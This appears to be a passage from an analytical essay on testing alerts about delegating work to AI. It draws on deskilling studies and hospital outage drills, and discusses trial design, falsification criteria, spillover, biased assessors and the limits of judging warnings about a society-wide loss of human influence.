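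The closest medical study to a take-back drill concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI software can highlight possible polyps (growths). In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used such software. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before using the software and 27.2% afterwards. The rate for inexperienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but almost no change remained after adjustment for differences between patients.

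A Polish study had found the opposite. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after four centres introduced it. The share of these examinations in which 19 experienced doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, whereas the Norwegians had stopped.

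The two results may also conflict less than they seem. The Norwegian interval for experienced doctors still includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Neither study was randomised, so seasons or a different mix of patients could explain the Polish decline. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors gained more than a year of practice during the study, which could have hidden a loss of skill. An agency should therefore expect to learn little from a single before-and-after drill without a comparison group.

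Randomised experiments remove that problem but have so far tested only short tasks. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some people an AI assistant for a set of fraction problems, then removed it without warning. In the better controlled of their two fraction experiments, with 585 people in the analysis, those who had used the assistant solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for those who had never had it. The whole session took about 15 minutes, which is too short to lose a skill, so reduced effort and missed practice are more likely causes. Staff who have delegated a task for two years might do far worse, or they might recover after an hour.

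Staff confidence can't replace a drill. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), players with AI help finished a round of a board game holding 27 of 64 discs on average, compared with 22 for players without help. They had no reliable advantage in rounds without the AI, yet they rated their own success more highly. Those who scored best with help tended to score worse without it.

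Organisations can run large drills. In *Digital Twin–Based Virtual Hospital Platform for IT Outage Disaster Response Training*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 60 staff at a South Korean hospital respond to a simulated outage of its record and ordering systems, and the staff completed all seven simulated outpatient cases. But the hospital sees about 3,500 outpatients a day, and the staff had an emergency prescription program to fall back on, so the exercise tested a procedure more than the hospital's capacity. Bae and colleagues also mention a German exercise that simulated an attacker altering the readings on patient monitors, in which only about 60% of the nurses noticed that something was wrong. A delegation drill should include a silent failure like this, because in a real one nobody tells staff when to take over.

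Drills can also reveal mundane obstacles. *When all computers shut down*, an account of a cyber-attack on a general hospital, mentions that staff lost their contact lists, which were stored on the hospital's computers. The paper's checklist includes printed forms in every department and training in keeping records by hand.

Regular testing can be part of routine work. *Flight rules for clinical AI* proposes a minimum amount of practice without AI for doctors, and notes that Britain's screening programme for diabetic eye disease already tests its human graders regularly. But drills also give staff practice, so running them is itself a response to the alert. If every reviewer in the delayed group took part each month, the drills could remove the hazard that the trial was meant to observe. Evaluators should test a small random sample of staff each time, and leave some agencies without drills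 until the end.

### What would count against an alert

The register should state which results would count against the alert and what the alert's author will do if they occur, such as raise the threshold or withdraw the warning.

One such result is that the hazard does not grow where nobody acts. The forecaster in the example expects staff in the delayed group to lose skill. If those staff catch as many planted errors after six months as at the start, the forecaster has the mechanism wrong, even if some agencies suffer harm for other reasons. Gan and Gan similarly accept that if people practice less but keep their skill, this would suggest that the process of loss they assume is weak for that task.

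If alerted agencies suffer harm at the same rate whether or not they respond, that also counts against the people who issued the alert, but the meaning depends on how high the rate is. If 2 of 20 agencies in each group suffer harm, the same rate as among agencies without an alert, the alert was probably false. If 9 of 20 in each group do, the alert identified a real danger but the response failed, so the forecaster can claim credit for the warning but not for preventing harm.

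Groups of 20 will often look equal by chance, so the register should define how close counts as equal. It might require an interval that rules out any reduction larger than 10 points. A trial too small to meet that standard is inconclusive, and neither side should present it as a win.

If an improvement began before the response to an alert, that counts against the claim that the response caused it. The same timing test ruled out the swine flu vaccine. Suppose disputed refusals peaked in March and agencies restored review in May. Nobody could credit the warning unless the log showed an earlier response, such as managers reacting in February to a draft of the alert. The log should record when each agency first heard of the alert, to prevent people from inventing an earlier response afterwards.

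### Spillover, rare harm and delay

Agencies in the delayed group will probably hear about the alert and may quietly take precautions. An AI supplier may also correct a fault for all its customers at once. Either would make the response look less useful than it was. The response can also look more useful than it was if the prompt group hires reviewers away from the delayed one.

To limit this, the government can randomize whole clusters of agencies that share a supplier or a head office, much as Gan and Gan suggest for teams. That reduces the independent evidence. If 40 agencies buy from eight suppliers and agencies with the same supplier behave alike, evaluators may learn little more from the trial than they would from comparing four suppliers with four others.

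Alerts about rare harm are harder to score. If 2% of agencies suffered harm without a response and 1% with one, a trial would need about 2,300 agencies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and no country has that many similar agencies. Evaluators could count wrongful refusals in each agency instead of classing the whole agency as harmed or unharmed. They could also rely more on drills, in which they can plant as many errors as they need. But drills test only for the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant, and better drill scores do not prove that fewer claimants lost money.

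In the example, the delay may have harmed claimants at about six more agencies than if review had been prompt. As with the hospital alarms, the delay is defensible because some agencies had to wait anyway, but it would not be if a wrong decision could kill or imprison someone.

Even a justified delay needs safeguards. Claimants should keep the right to have a person reconsider their case, and auditors should correct every wrongful refusal they find. An independent group could review the results after three months and end the delay if the gap is already large. Stopping early tends to exaggerate the estimated benefit, but that is better than leaving claimants at risk for the sake of a more accurate estimate.

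### Assessors with a stake in the result

Almost everyone who supplies data to the register may want a particular result. The forecaster wants the data to show harm in the delayed group, the AI supplier wants the data to show no harm anywhere, and agency managers want their reviews to look thorough. The forecaster should therefore not choose the auditors, and managers should not choose the drill cases or the staff who take part.

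Auditors should judge each refusal without knowing which group it came from. This is fairly easy with paper files once somebody has removed the agency's name and any mention of a reviewer. It is harder to hide the group from examiners during a drill, but they can mark written answers later, mixed with answers from other agencies.

Managers may also improve the indicator without changing the work, by having clerks open files without reading them. Planted errors reveal this, because those clerks will miss the errors.

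### A single society-wide transition

The procedure cannot test the largest claim about delegation, that people across a whole society will lose influence over their institutions. That transition would happen only once, with no delayed group for comparison, and nobody can estimate a forecaster's error from a single case. If governments acted and people kept their influence, nobody could calculate how much the warning had contributed.

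Comparing places that delegate at different speeds would still help while those differences last, but some of the feared effects would appear only once nearly everyone had delegated. For example, a government might depend less on taxes from wages if the whole economy stopped needing workers, but not if a single agency stopped needing clerks.

Evaluators would have to judge an alert mainly by whether the events it predicted occurred, and in the predicted order, where people had not yet responded. Suppose the alert's author registers four intermediate events and gives each an 80% chance of occurring within five years if nobody responds, while a critic gives each a 40% chance. Someone who initially thinks the author's account is 20% likely to be right should raise that to 80% if all four events occur, and lower it to 10% if only two do.

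This assumes that the four events are independent. If one cause, such as a cheaper AI model, would produce all four whether or not the larger danger was real, together they provide little more evidence than one would. The author should therefore choose events that a harmless spread of AI would not produce. A growing share of work done by AI is a poor choice because both sides expect it. Repeated failures in take-back drills, or officials trying and failing to reverse a policy, would distinguish a dangerous spread of AI from a harmless one much better.

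Chemists could judge the ozone warning without seeing what would have happened if it had been ignored, because they could measure the chlorine and test its effect on ozone. Drills can measure whether people can still take work back from AI, but nobody has an equally reliable account of what institutions do once they no longer need people. An official who claims to have prevented that outcome should publish how likely they assume it would have been without a response, include the critics' figure, and present both as estimates.
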